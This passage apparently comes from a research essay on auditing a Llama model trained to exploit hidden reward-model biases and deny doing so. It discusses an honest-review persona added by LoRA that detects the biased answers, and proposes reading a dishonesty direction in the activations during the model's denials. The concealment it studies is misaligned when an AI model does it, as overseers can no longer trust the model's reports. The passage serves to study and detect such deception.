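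The original Llama model caught almost half of the biased answers without knowing about the biases, so some biases were noticeable as odd details. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the review instruction. Neither point comes close to explaining the rise from 0% to over 96%, since the persona approved nearly as many clean answers as the original model.

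The result shows that the auditing-game model had kept usable knowledge of the biases, but not that this knowledge was present in the activations while the model was answering. The most accurate versions processed the answer again under the new persona and could use the model's weights to recognise a bias in the text. The versions with fixed activations are closer to what a trait direction measures. Their overall accuracy was lower, at 84.8% and 87.3%, and they could still use the weights while writing the review.

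Like the enterprise line for Bird Labs, the added LoRA changes which persona is speaking, and the same network then generates a very different description of itself. Researchers could use this change as another test of a frozen dishonesty direction, reading it while the auditing-game model generates a denial that it exploited a bias and again while the honest persona generates a review of the same answer. A higher reading during the denial would suggest that the direction responds to the concealment, provided the original Llama model showed no such difference on the same text. Similar readings would mean that the direction can't distinguish the denial from an honest report, even though Dietz and colleagues had elicited the model's knowledge of the biases.
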